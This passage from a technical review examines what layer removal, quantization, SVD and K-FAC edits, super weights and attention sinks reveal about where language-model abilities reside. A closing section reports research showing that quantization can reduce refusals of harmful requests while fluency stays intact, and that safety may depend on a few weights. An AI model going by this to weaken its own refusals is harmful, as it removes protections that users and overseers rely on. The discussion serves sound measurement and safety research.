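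This complicates their broader conclusion that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. They scored common-sense questions and retrieval mostly by comparing probabilities, but they scored GSM8K on written solutions, so the difference in depth could come from the scoring method. Their results on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, fit this explanation fairly well. When they scored it by comparing probabilities, removing a layer lowered the score by at most 6 to 8 points. The largest drops came from removing early layers, and smaller drops extended into the middle layers.

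On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B depended heavily on a few layers, including 6, 23 and 35 (the last layer, since numbering starts from zero). Removing one of the most sensitive layers reduced accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Song and colleagues then removed the 32 attention heads in layer 35 one at a time. Most removals made little difference, but some reduced accuracy by about 60 points. Heads that share keys and values tended to have similar effects.

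A 60-point loss from removing one head is too large to be noise, so these heads matter for producing correct GSM8K solutions. It is less certain that they are "reasoning heads", as Song and colleagues call them. The team tested the heads only on GSM8K, where a last-layer head might instead help the model write numbers, follow the answer format or stop at the right point. Testing the model on a simple copying task with the same heads removed could rule out some of these possibilities.

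The pattern was different in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model that Zhang and colleagues studied. Removing its shallow and middle layers reduced GSM8K accuracy more than removing its deeper layers. The original Llama-3.1-8B behaved similarly in the same test, although Song and colleagues had earlier reported that its GSM8K accuracy depended on middle and deep layers. Their own experiments therefore do not consistently support their claim that reasoning relies on deep layers.

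They also looked for important heads in the distilled Llama. Removing one head lowered the score by at most about 3 points in layer 12, 1.5 in layer 18 and 0.8 in layer 30. Even if none of a layer's 32 heads mattered and the test used all 1,319 GSM8K questions, the largest measured loss could easily be one or two points by chance. The losses in layers 18 and 30 are therefore no evidence of specialised heads, and the loss in layer 12 is only weak evidence. All three are far smaller than the 60-point losses in Qwen.

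### Why rounding and removal can point to different layers

| Study | Unit damaged | Method | Metric | Most sensitive place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One matrix | Rounding to 3 bits | Average of AIME, FOLIO and Temporal Sequences | Last-layer up projection, with layer-1 up close behind |
| Cim and colleagues | One type of matrix in every layer | Restoring it to 16 bits in a 4-bit model | Perplexity | Up and down projections |
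| Dewage and colleagues | One attention matrix | Rounding to 3 bits | Perplexity | Value matrices in seven of nine models |
| Wang and colleagues | One layer | Rounding to 3 bits | Perplexity and loss on mathematics | Last layer on both |
| *MXSens* | One layer | Rounding to 4 bits | Error in the final output | Early layers in three models, middle layers in one |
| Song and colleagues | One layer | Removal | MMLU, comparing probabilities | Earliest layers |
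| Song and colleagues | One layer | Removal | MMLU, written answers | Middle and deep layers as well |
| Song and colleagues | One layer or head | Removal | GSM8K, written solutions | Layers such as 6, 23 and 35 and a few heads in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B; shallow and middle layers in distilled Llama |

In the Llama models, rounding does the most damage in the last layer, while removal does the most damage in earlier ones. These results may be compatible, because removing a layer takes away its contribution to the residual stream, while rounding its weights adds an error that can be larger than that contribution. Suppose a layer's output in one direction is the sum of +50 from some weights and −49 from others. Removing the layer changes the stream by only 1 in that direction. If rounding raises the first part by 4% and shrinks the second by 4%, the sum becomes 52 − 47.04 = 4.96, an error of almost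 4. Later layers might correct such an error, but no layers follow the last one, so rounding it could be harmful even if removing it is fairly safe.

A model can also learn to do without parts it once needed. In *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gradually removed the last two layers of Llama3-8B and 7,000 units from the feed-forward block of each remaining layer, training the model on mathematics problems after each step. The model shrank from 8 to 5 billion weights, but its GSM8K score fell only from 54.7% to 52.5%. When they removed the same parts all at once and then trained the model on the same data, the score was 44.6%.

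In Wang and colleagues' tests of the same model, the last layer was by far the most sensitive to rounding. The retrained model does almost as well without it, so that sensitivity does not mean mathematical reasoning can only take place there. But the retraining does not show where the original model did its reasoning, because the smaller model learned new skills as well as recovering old ones. Zhao and colleagues drew on more than a million mathematics problems with worked solutions to retrain it, and it scored higher than the original on two harder mathematics tests.

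## Removing directions inside weight matrices

A matrix that is sensitive to rounding may have several functions. For example, it might make "Rome" a more likely output when its input points in one direction, and help compute the next digit of a sum when its input points in another. Rounding or removing the whole matrix disrupts both functions, so the scores can't separate them. Some researchers have therefore removed only certain directions from a matrix. When Merullo and colleagues removed directions that ordinary text rarely uses, their model recited far fewer memorized passages and got worse at factual recall and arithmetic, but it mostly kept its ability to solve logic problems.

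### LASER and small singular values

An older way to split a matrix into directions is singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far the input extends along a direction v, multiplies that by a number σ (the singular value), and adds the result to the output along a direction u. The v directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u directions. The terms are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest, and keeping only the first k gives the closest possible approximation to the original matrix with k terms.

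In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) deleted the terms with the smallest singular values from one matrix at a time, a method they called LASER. Some scores rose, though the researchers had expected little change. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, correctly answered 13.1% of the questions in CounterFact, a set of simple facts such as a person's mother tongue. Keeping only about 1% of the terms in the first feed-forward matrix of the last layer raised this to 24.0%. They chose the matrix using a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest, so the gain was not just due to a lucky choice of matrix. Similar cuts in early feed-forward layers harmed performance, and cuts in attention matrices made little difference.

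Most of the facts that GPT-J gained appear rarely in its training data. Before the cut, it had often answered questions about them with a common word such as "the". When Sharma and colleagues instead kept only the terms with small singular values, the model gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language. They suggested that these terms and those with large singular values produce conflicting answers, which combine into a meaningless one.

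Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, found a simpler explanation. Given "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B gave "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Spain" 0.08. After LASER, the figures were 0.03 and 0.30. The original model still had the fact, since it went on to write "the north of Spain" and predicted "Spain" when the prompt ended with "in the country of". GPT-J had only one token for each CounterFact answer, so an answer that began with "the" counted as wrong. LASER may therefore have removed a tendency to write "the" after "in", which would not show where the model stores the fact about Madrid.

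The results on mathematics also suggest that LASER mainly changes how a model answers. With one worked example in the prompt, LASER raised the GSM8K score of Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, from 56.0% to 66.1%. With eight examples, which show the expected form of an answer more clearly, the score fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 2.2 points with eight examples.

Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Compress to Impress* that one decomposition per matrix is too crude because different rows may serve different functions, so they split the rows into blocks and decomposed each separately. Their largest gain over LASER came on a test of whether one statement about people's beliefs implies another, where GPT-J scored 62.9%, up from 38.3% with LASER. This gain is doubtful. The test has two possible answers, and the original GPT-J and a very different model,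 RoBERTa, both scored exactly 37.1%. Since 37.1 and 62.9 add to 100, GPT-J may have switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. On the other seven tests, splitting the rows improved on LASER by an average of only 0.6 percentage points.

Deleting small singular values can also harm a model. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time from all the up or down projections of a small Pythia model. Deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting a tenth from the middle of the range. In BERT, deleting the smallest tenth before training the model on a set of yes-or-no questions hardly affected accuracy, but deleting it after that training reduced accuracy sharply.

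A singular value measures how much a matrix scales inputs along a direction, but not how large those inputs are or whether the output affects the prediction. For example, a term with σ = 5 and inputs of size 1 contributes 5 to the output, while a term with σ = 0.5 and inputs of size 20 contributes 10.

### Finding the directions that text rarely uses

Merullo and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire took into account both the inputs and the effect on the prediction. They wanted to rank directions by curvature, but a matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, so its Hessian (the table of second derivatives) would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. They instead used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller tables.

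They first ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text. At each token they recorded the matrix's input a and the gradient g, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each entry of the matrix's output. To compute the loss, they drew the next token from the model's own predictions instead of using the real one. They then averaged the products of every pair of input entries, and did the same for the gradient entries:

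A = average of a aᵀ
G = average of g gᵀ

The eigenvectors of A are perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂ and so on. The eigenvalue μⱼ is the average squared size of the input along vⱼ. Similarly, G has output directions uᵢ, and λᵢ is the average squared slope of the loss along uᵢ. With these directions as the columns of U_A and U_G, the matrix can be rewritten as

C = U_Gᵀ W U_A

Each entry Cᵢⱼ measures how strongly the matrix turns input along vⱼ into output along uᵢ. Changing that entry by a small amount ε changes the output along uᵢ by ε times the input along vⱼ, so the loss changes by about ε(vⱼ·a)(uᵢ·g). If inputs and gradients vary independently, as K-FAC assumes, the average square of this change is ε²λᵢμⱼ. The product λᵢμⱼ is the estimated curvature for the pair.

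Suppose a matrix has only two input directions and two output directions:

| | μ₁ = 9 | μ₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ = 4 | 36 | 4 |
| λ₂ = 1 | 9 | 1 |

The four curvatures add up to 50. To retain at least 60% of the total, the edit keeps the pair with 36 and sets the other three entries of C to zero. To retain 90%, it also keeps the pair with 9. Multiplying the edited C by U_G on the left and U_Aᵀ on the right turns it back into an ordinary weight matrix.

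### Why memorized examples look flat on average

Earlier research linked memorization to sharp curvature, but it measured one example at a time. When curvature is averaged over many examples, memorization can appear in the flattest directions. Imagine 1,000 memorized passages, each of which depends on its own direction. If the curvature along that direction is 100 for its own passage and zero for the other 999, the average is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of only 5 for every passage has an average of 5, so it ranks far higher. Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions "largely cancel", but this kind of curvature is never negative, so averaging dilutes it instead of cancelling it.

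Studies of image generators have found both patterns. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the training images a generator copies have higher curvature than those it doesn't copy. *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) associates memorization with directions of low curvature.

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in a small image classifier, where they could compute this curvature exactly within each layer. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the training set, so the network had to memorize them. When they kept only the 45 or so sharpest directions in the first layer, the network classified real photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise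 images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions.

The directions for different memorized examples partly overlapped, though. When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine sharpest directions for a single noise image, accuracy across all the noise images fell from 100% to 76%. In networks trained with some wrong labels, they could separate memorized answers from real learning much better when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images.

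### What OLMo-2 lost and kept

Merullo and colleagues edited the gate and up projections in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, and kept 60% of the curvature in each. To test recitation, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorized from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. For historical quotations, they checked the last eight tokens.

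| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| GSM8K | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| PopQA, facts from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| TriviaQA, facts from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| TriviaQA with a relevant document | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.3 | 85.4 | 99% |
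| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

The model started with nearly the same score on both TriviaQA tests, but it lost 13 points when it had to remember the answer and 4 when it could find the answer in a document. When it had to rely on memory, accuracy generally fell more for rarer relations. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city.

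The evidence on logic is a little weak because the model was already close to guessing on one set of problems, which involve tracking objects as people swap them. Before the edit, it scored 35% with three options, 20% with five and 15% with seven, so these scores had little room to fall. True-or-false expressions provide better evidence, as does a test of working out who is lying, where the model scored 82% before the edit and 83% after.

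Merullo and colleagues also measured how strongly different texts activate each direction. At the input to layer 22, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, and ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorized passages did. In the edited layers, arithmetic problems resembled memorized passages in this respect, while questions that came with a relevant fact resembled ordinary text. These measurements come from the unedited model, so unlike accuracy after the edit, they do not depend on how easily its answers are disrupted.

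### A single dissociation between arithmetic and logic

The edit damaged arithmetic but largely spared logic, which is a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require an edit that damages logic and spares arithmetic. Without such an edit, it remains possible that logic survived because its answers had larger margins, which Merullo and colleagues did not measure.

A comparison of the K-FAC edit with BalancedSubnet shows that arithmetic isn't always the first ability to fail. BalancedSubnet learns which individual weights to delete so that a model forgets a chosen set of passages. It raised OLMo-2's perplexity from 19.0 to 23.6, and the K-FAC edit raised it to a similar 22.8.

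| Test | Original | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Judging whether sentences about sport are plausible | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

Each method badly damaged the ability that the other spared, so one ability being more fragile than the other cannot explain both results. But BalancedSubnet sometimes made the model write nonsense, such as the word "measure" over and over, which may have lowered the sports score. Neither method clearly damaged logic while sparing arithmetic.

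The drop in arithmetic is a problem for studies that treat GSM8K as a test of reasoning and TriviaQA as a test of knowledge. The edit lowered scores on both, GSM8K more than TriviaQA, but largely spared other kinds of reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly worked out that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added these up to 220 instead of 260. Many wrong answers on GSM8K after compression could be arithmetic errors like this one, and scoring only final answers would not reveal it.

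Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations: the model may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Their results cannot distinguish the two, because both would depend on directions that are flat on average. They fit a division between widely and narrowly used directions better than one between reasoning and knowledge.

### Where the memorized passages are

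The edit does not show that layers 23 to 25 are the only place where the model stores memorized text. Merullo and colleagues chose those layers by trying many combinations and checking which stopped recitation. They got almost the same result with an edit based on singular values in layer 21 alone, which reduced exact recitation of training passages to 3.0% and of quotations to 17.5%, with a perplexity of 22.5. Recitation may need several layers in turn, in which case disrupting any of them could stop it. They reported results on the full set of reasoning and knowledge tests only for K-FAC and BalancedSubnet, so it is unclear whether the singular-value edit also preserves logical reasoning.

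They also don't claim to have erased the passages. When they shifted the starting point of the prompts, the edited model correctly recited an average of 13.3 tokens, up from 6.6. They expect that further training could bring back more. They warn that K-FAC is an approximation and that its smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unreliable, although they don't think this affects the edit.

### How the edit differs from ordinary pruning

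Ordinary pruning also tends to discard what average text rarely uses. Wanda's scores depend on the size of each weight's input, which the diagonal of A also measures. But the K-FAC edit deletes combinations of weights rather than individual ones, and it uses the gradients, which Wanda does not.

The K-FAC edit also ignores how large an entry of C is. Under the formula from Optimal Brain Damage (half the curvature times the square of the entry), an entry of 3 with a curvature of 4 scores 18, and an entry of 0.1 with a curvature of 9 scores 0.045. Optimal Brain Damage would delete the entry of 0.1 first, while the K-FAC edit would start with the entry of 3 because its curvature is lower. *EigenDamage* (2019) had already applied Hessian-based pruning in K-FAC directions, where interactions between entries are weaker, to make networks smaller. Merullo and colleagues instead wanted to find out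 what the flat directions do, so they removed large entries as well.

The K-FAC experiments did not include a comparison with Wanda pruning on the same six matrices. If Wanda also damaged arithmetic and facts but spared logic, the K-FAC directions would add little to what ordinary pruning can show. At least part of that result is plausible, because GSM8K performance was often more fragile under Wanda than under random noise, and the score after pruning depended on the calibration text.

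The choice of text could matter just as much for K-FAC. If arithmetic directions look flat because most text contains few sums, computing A and G on worked calculations should make those directions look sharper, and the edit should spare them. Researchers could then look for the missing half of the double dissociation by removing the directions that are sharp for logic problems but flat for arithmetic, and testing whether the model fails at logic problems but can still do arithmetic.

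## Massive activations, attention sinks and critical single weights

Merullo and colleagues edited six whole matrices of OLMo-2 and left many of its abilities intact, but deleting a single weight can do far more harm. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one weight of Llama-7B to zero cut its average accuracy on seven tests from 70% to 35% and left it unable to write coherent text. That weight helps to produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, that hardly depend on what the text says, so the damage from deleting it doesn't show that nearly all the model's abilities are located there.

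### A constant that the model needs

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of these values. For a short sentence, the residual stream of Llama-2-7B holds about 40,000 numbers at each layer, and at most four of them are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median size of all the numbers is 0.2. The massive ones appear in the same two channels (entries of the vector), 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

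The researchers changed only these values, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run normally. The table shows average accuracy on five tests.

| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.95% | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 36.75% | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 68.94% | 71.92% |

Guessing would give about 40% on these tests, so setting the values to zero left no measurable ability. Doing the same to an equal number of ordinary activations did no harm. Replacing the values with their averages caused no loss, although the averages came from 100 unrelated texts and so contained no information about the question. The values therefore cannot be storing a particular fact or a step in a calculation, but later layers still depend on a constant being present. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer mean ablation to zero ablation for this reason.

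Mingjie Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations work like bias terms, fixed numbers that a network adds regardless of its input. When they trained models with explicit biases in the attention blocks, massive activations did not form.

### How an early layer produces the spikes

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward blocks add extreme values to a few channels at a few tokens. The residual stream carries these spikes forward, because the middle blocks add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to the same channels. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel the spikes by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. Llama-2-7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Its spikes appear in block 4 and disappear in block 62.

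In Llama-3-8B, the cancelling block is in the last layer, which Wang and colleagues found to be by far the most sensitive to rounding. Faulty cancellation probably doesn't explain that sensitivity, because no later attention block could spread the error beyond the few tokens with spikes.

A feed-forward block can produce such large values because it multiplies the outputs of its gate and up projections. At the spike tokens of Llama-2-7B, the SiLU function leaves the gate's output almost unchanged, so the block multiplies two quantities that both grow in proportion to the input. In a spike channel k, one input direction dominates the result:

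output_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

Here x is the normalised input, s is a unit vector, and λ_k is a large number specific to channel k. The block in effect squares the input's component along s and multiplies the result by λ_k. With λ_k = 50, a component of 1 produces 50, and a component of 7 produces 2,450. All the spike channels share nearly the same s, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

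The first token points along s because it can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. In the seven models tested, over 98% of vocabulary tokens produced spikes when placed first. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the normalisation before the feed-forward block also amplifies the first token. They argue that the spikes emerge in a single layer, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. This may not hold for every model, since Shangwen Sun and colleagues (2026) list two such layers in Qwen2.5-7B.

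Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested whether SiLU really leaves the gate's output almost unchanged. This was approximately true in only one of six models, Llama-2-7B. They derived a similar formula without the assumption, for the case where one input channel has a large value c:

output ≈ c² (α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + …)

Each w is a column of the down projection rescaled to length one, and each α depends only on the weights. SiLU removes some of the terms, but the output still grows with the square of c. One to three columns dominate the sum, and their largest entries are in the spike channels.

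In Llama-3.2-1B, the controlling input is channel 894 of 2,048. In one example, its value at the first token was 8.8, while every other channel was below 2 in absolute value. Mao and colleagues also fed the block random vectors. The output spiked when they moved the largest value into channel 894, but not when they moved it into channel 0 or 1742.

### From spikes to attention sinks

Normalisation makes the vectors of tokens with these spikes nearly identical. It divides each token's residual stream by its length and multiplies it by the square root of the number of channels. Suppose a token has 4,096 channels, with values of 2,600 and −1,500 in two of them and ±0.5 in the rest. Its length is about 3,000, so normalisation reduces the two spikes to 55 and −32 and everything else to about ±0.01. Another token with the same spikes may have different values in the other channels, but these also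 shrink to almost nothing, so the two vectors are nearly identical. A token with ±0.5 in every channel would have ±1 in every channel.

Attention heads compute their keys from the normalised vector, so a spike token has almost the same key in every prompt. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than the other keys, so the spike token receives most of the attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head must always attend to something. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites an interpretation in which the sink absorbs surplus attention without contributing to the head's output.

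Mao and colleagues tested the connection between massive activations and attention sinks by changing channel 894 at the first token, which normally received 89% of the attention in the next layer. When they set the channel to −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and the token's share of attention fell to about 46%. The share stayed near 89% when they set the channel to zero, so the sink does not need the channel's usual large positive value, although a strongly negative value can weaken it.

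Attention sinks also have causes other than massive activations. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), zeroing the rows of the key matrices that read the massive activations weakened the sink but did not remove it. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compares GPT-2, Pythia and Llama and concludes that the causal link between massive activations and sinks depends on the architecture.

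### Super weights and massive weights

Two studies from 2024 traced massive activations to particular weights before later work explained the mechanism in more detail. Yu and colleagues looked for large weights in the down projections that multiply very large inputs. They found one to six of these "super weights" in each model they list, mostly in early layers. Removing the one in Llama-7B raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211, whereas removing 7,000 other large weights, some larger than the super weight, raised it only to 6.1.

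Removing the super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation but not the weight, accuracy rose from 35% to 50%, which they describe as recovering about 42% of the loss. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven restored scores may be copying errors. They match the undamaged model's scores to the second decimal place, although perplexity was still 721. On the other five tests, restoring the activation recovered about 31% of the loss. The weight also feeds the same channel at all the other tokens, which could account for some of the remaining damage.

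Three studies of Llama-2-7B agree closely. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations in channel 2533, starting at the second layer. Yu and colleagues then found the model's super weight in that layer's down projection, in the entry that connects unit 7890 to channel 2533. Mao and colleagues later identified column 7890 as one of two that dominate the output of the same block. These studies traced the source of this constant activation almost to a single weight, but zeroing the activation damaged every ability they measured. Locating a weight precisely and showing that its removal does severe damage is therefore not enough to link it to a particular ability.

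In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed that removing super weights at the published positions greatly increases perplexity in five models. In five other models they removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect, so size alone does not make a weight critical. When they trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 61% to 26%, about what guessing gives. Training the same number of random weights in the down projections raised accuracy from 61% to 64%.

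*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) studied the weights that produce the large inputs to the down projection. In Llama-3-8B, these "massive weights" are five rows in each of the gate and up projections of the second layer, or 0.0005% of the model. Setting them to zero reduced average accuracy from 73.0% to 39.4%. Keeping only those rows and zeroing the rest of the two matrices left accuracy at 71.0%, but more than doubled perplexity.

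A model can also learn to depend less on these weights. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B while randomly switching off the massive weights, less often as training went on. Zeroing the top three rows in each matrix then lowered the model's score from 76.4% to 72.7%, compared with a drop from 76.1% to 40.3% for a model fine-tuned without this step. The two models were about equally accurate before the zeroing, so the difference in fragility is weak evidence of what they could do.

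In Zhang and colleagues' tests, rounding the first layer's up projection nearly eliminated performance on AIME but hardly affected Temporal Sequences. Mao and colleagues found that the same model's spikes arise one layer later, so the rounding could have removed them, but that would probably have affected Temporal Sequences too.

### Why outliers make rounding harder

A massive activation widens the rounding step for every value quantised with it, just as a large weight does. At 4 bits, values of ±1 in ordinary tokens would round to zero if they shared a step with the normalised spike of 55. Giving each token its own step confines this problem to the token with the spike.

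Another solution is to store the outlier separately. Yu and colleagues replaced one massive activation per matrix input with a median value, rounded everything to 8 bits, and then put the original value back. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Unrounded | Plain 8-bit rounding | Outlier kept at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 |
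| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 |

This removed 60% of the damage in Llama-7B and 76% in OLMo-7B, but only about 14% in Mistral-7B, which had little damage to begin with. Large weights can cause similar damage. *Float8@2bits* (2026) reports that leaving the layers that contain super weights unrounded restores the expected performance of its 8-bit integer format.

Some quantization methods rotate the activations instead. A rotation R mixes the channels without changing the vector's length, and the method applies the reverse rotation to the weights:

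(W Rᵀ)(R x) = W x

Before rounding, the product is exactly the same. But a spike of 2,600 in one channel can become about 41 in each of 4,096 channels, so the rounding grid is much finer. The matrix still does the same job, and rounding can now do much less harm. A map of the matrices most sensitive to rounding could therefore change even though no ability has moved.

### Models trained without spikes or sinks

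Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained a series of models with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
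| Normalising each channel separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Adjustable gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No training loss on the first 1,024 or so positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Both normalisation changes greatly reduced the spikes but kept the sinks. Ignoring the early positions removed most of the sinks but made the spikes ten times larger. The gate suppressed both spikes and sinks. None of these models predicted text worse than the standard one, so neither spikes nor sinks are necessary for good predictions.

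The evidence is similar for Google's Gemma-2 models, which also normalise each block's output. Oh and colleagues found no attention sinks in these models and could zero the whole gate and up projections of the layer they targeted without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

### Do attention sinks matter for reasoning?

Attention sinks may still be useful to the models that have them. Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words, because attention given to the first token is not available for distant ones. Heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens, and sinks became much rarer when training ignored the early positions, where only short contexts are available. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* cites a proof that some attention computations require a sink, and a study suggesting that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging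 makes the tokens' vectors too similar. But these functions would be useful for almost any text, so they don't connect sinks to reasoning in particular.

Shi and colleagues tested sinks more directly by masking channels of the first token before each attention block, starting at the layer where the spikes emerge. Masking 10% to 70% of the channels slightly improved most scores. Masking all of them in an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B reduced MMLU from 53.8% to 27.7%, close to guessing. But a copy fine-tuned on mathematics scored 20.9% on GSM8K with all channels masked and 20.3% with none masked.

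The two copies had different training, so comparing them can't show that sinks matter for knowledge but not for mathematics. The instruction-tuned copy also fell from 37.3% to 20.9% on MathQA, which is about what guessing gives. The GSM8K scores were low to begin with, perhaps because answers were limited to 128 tokens. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the full mask in place, it scored 52.4% on MMLU, so it could largely learn to do without the masked information. With the mask in place during fine-tuning on mathematics, the GSM8K score fell to 14.6%, but the MATH-500 score stayed at about 43%.

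A collapse on mathematics problems may also be unrelated to mathematics. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes LLaDA-8B, which generates text by a different process from the other models discussed here. Removing its largest channel destroys its performance on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, but also makes it repeat itself whatever the prompt.

The strongest case for a link with reasoning comes from mixture-of-experts models, which split each feed-forward block into many smaller ones called experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a few experts produce the massive activations, and that removing them destroys the attention sinks. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, there are three such experts out of 6,144. Removing other experts at random hardly changed any score, but removing these three had large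 effects:

| Test | Before | After | Share kept | Share kept, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.6 | 42.4 | 47% | 47% |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 59.6 | 39.3 | 66% | 41% |
| MMLU | 77.8 | 56.0 | 72% | 59% |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 79.5 | 76.1 | 96% | 94% |

Su and colleagues concluded that these experts matter particularly for mathematical reasoning. But after correction for guessing, the model lost slightly more of its ability on HellaSwag than on GSM8K. The other two models they tested this way, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Mixtral, also lost more on at least one non-mathematical test. GSM8K is the only one of these tests that requires a written solution, so its score can easily fall for reasons other than weaker mathematical reasoning.

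Removing ten experts had a larger effect on DeepSeek-R1, reducing its score from 79% to zero on AIME 2024 and from 98% to 4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 72% to 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer. Su and colleagues tested R1 only on tasks that normally need long written answers, so it may have lost the ability to write coherently rather than the ability to reason.

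R1's perplexity rose only from 3.3 to 5.2, so a model can completely fail to produce long answers even when its perplexity changes only modestly. Shangwen Sun and colleagues measured only perplexity in the models they trained without spikes or sinks, so their results don't show whether those models reason as well as the standard one.

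## What compression shows about safety behaviour

DeepSeek-R1 may have failed on AIME after losing ten experts only because it could no longer write long answers. A refusal takes only one sentence, so compression could remove refusals and leave the model otherwise fluent. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Wei and colleagues that safety can depend on about 3% of a model's weights. If refusal depends on such a small, separable part of the model, a fall in refusals after compression may mean that this part was damaged. But the model may also have refused many requests by only a small margin, so almost any damage could reverse those decisions.

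### How much quantization changes refusals

In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) gave 520 harmful requests to eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, each at 16, 8 and 4 bits. When they searched the replies for refusal phrases, they found 4.7 percentage points fewer refusals at 4 bits than at 16. Two people then labelled a sample of 100 replies, and the researchers used these labels to correct the totals. In the corrected totals, refusals fell by 3.6 points, from 63.6% at 16 bits to 60.0% at 4 bits, and harmful answers rose by 2.6 points. The remaining replies neither refused nor gave harmful help. The correction assumes that the automatic labels were equally reliable at both precisions, and the sample was too small to test this.

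Individual models varied widely around the average. SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate, measured by the phrase search, fell by 18.5 points at 4 bits but rose by 10.2 points at 8 bits. At 4 bits, refusals of harmless requests rose by 22.4 points in one Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in another. Losing a safety component would not explain why rounding sometimes makes a model refuse more often.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covers 45 compressed versions of six models and reports much larger losses. In nine versions, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points, although text quality, measured by similarity to reference texts, improved or hardly changed. The table shows five of the nine.

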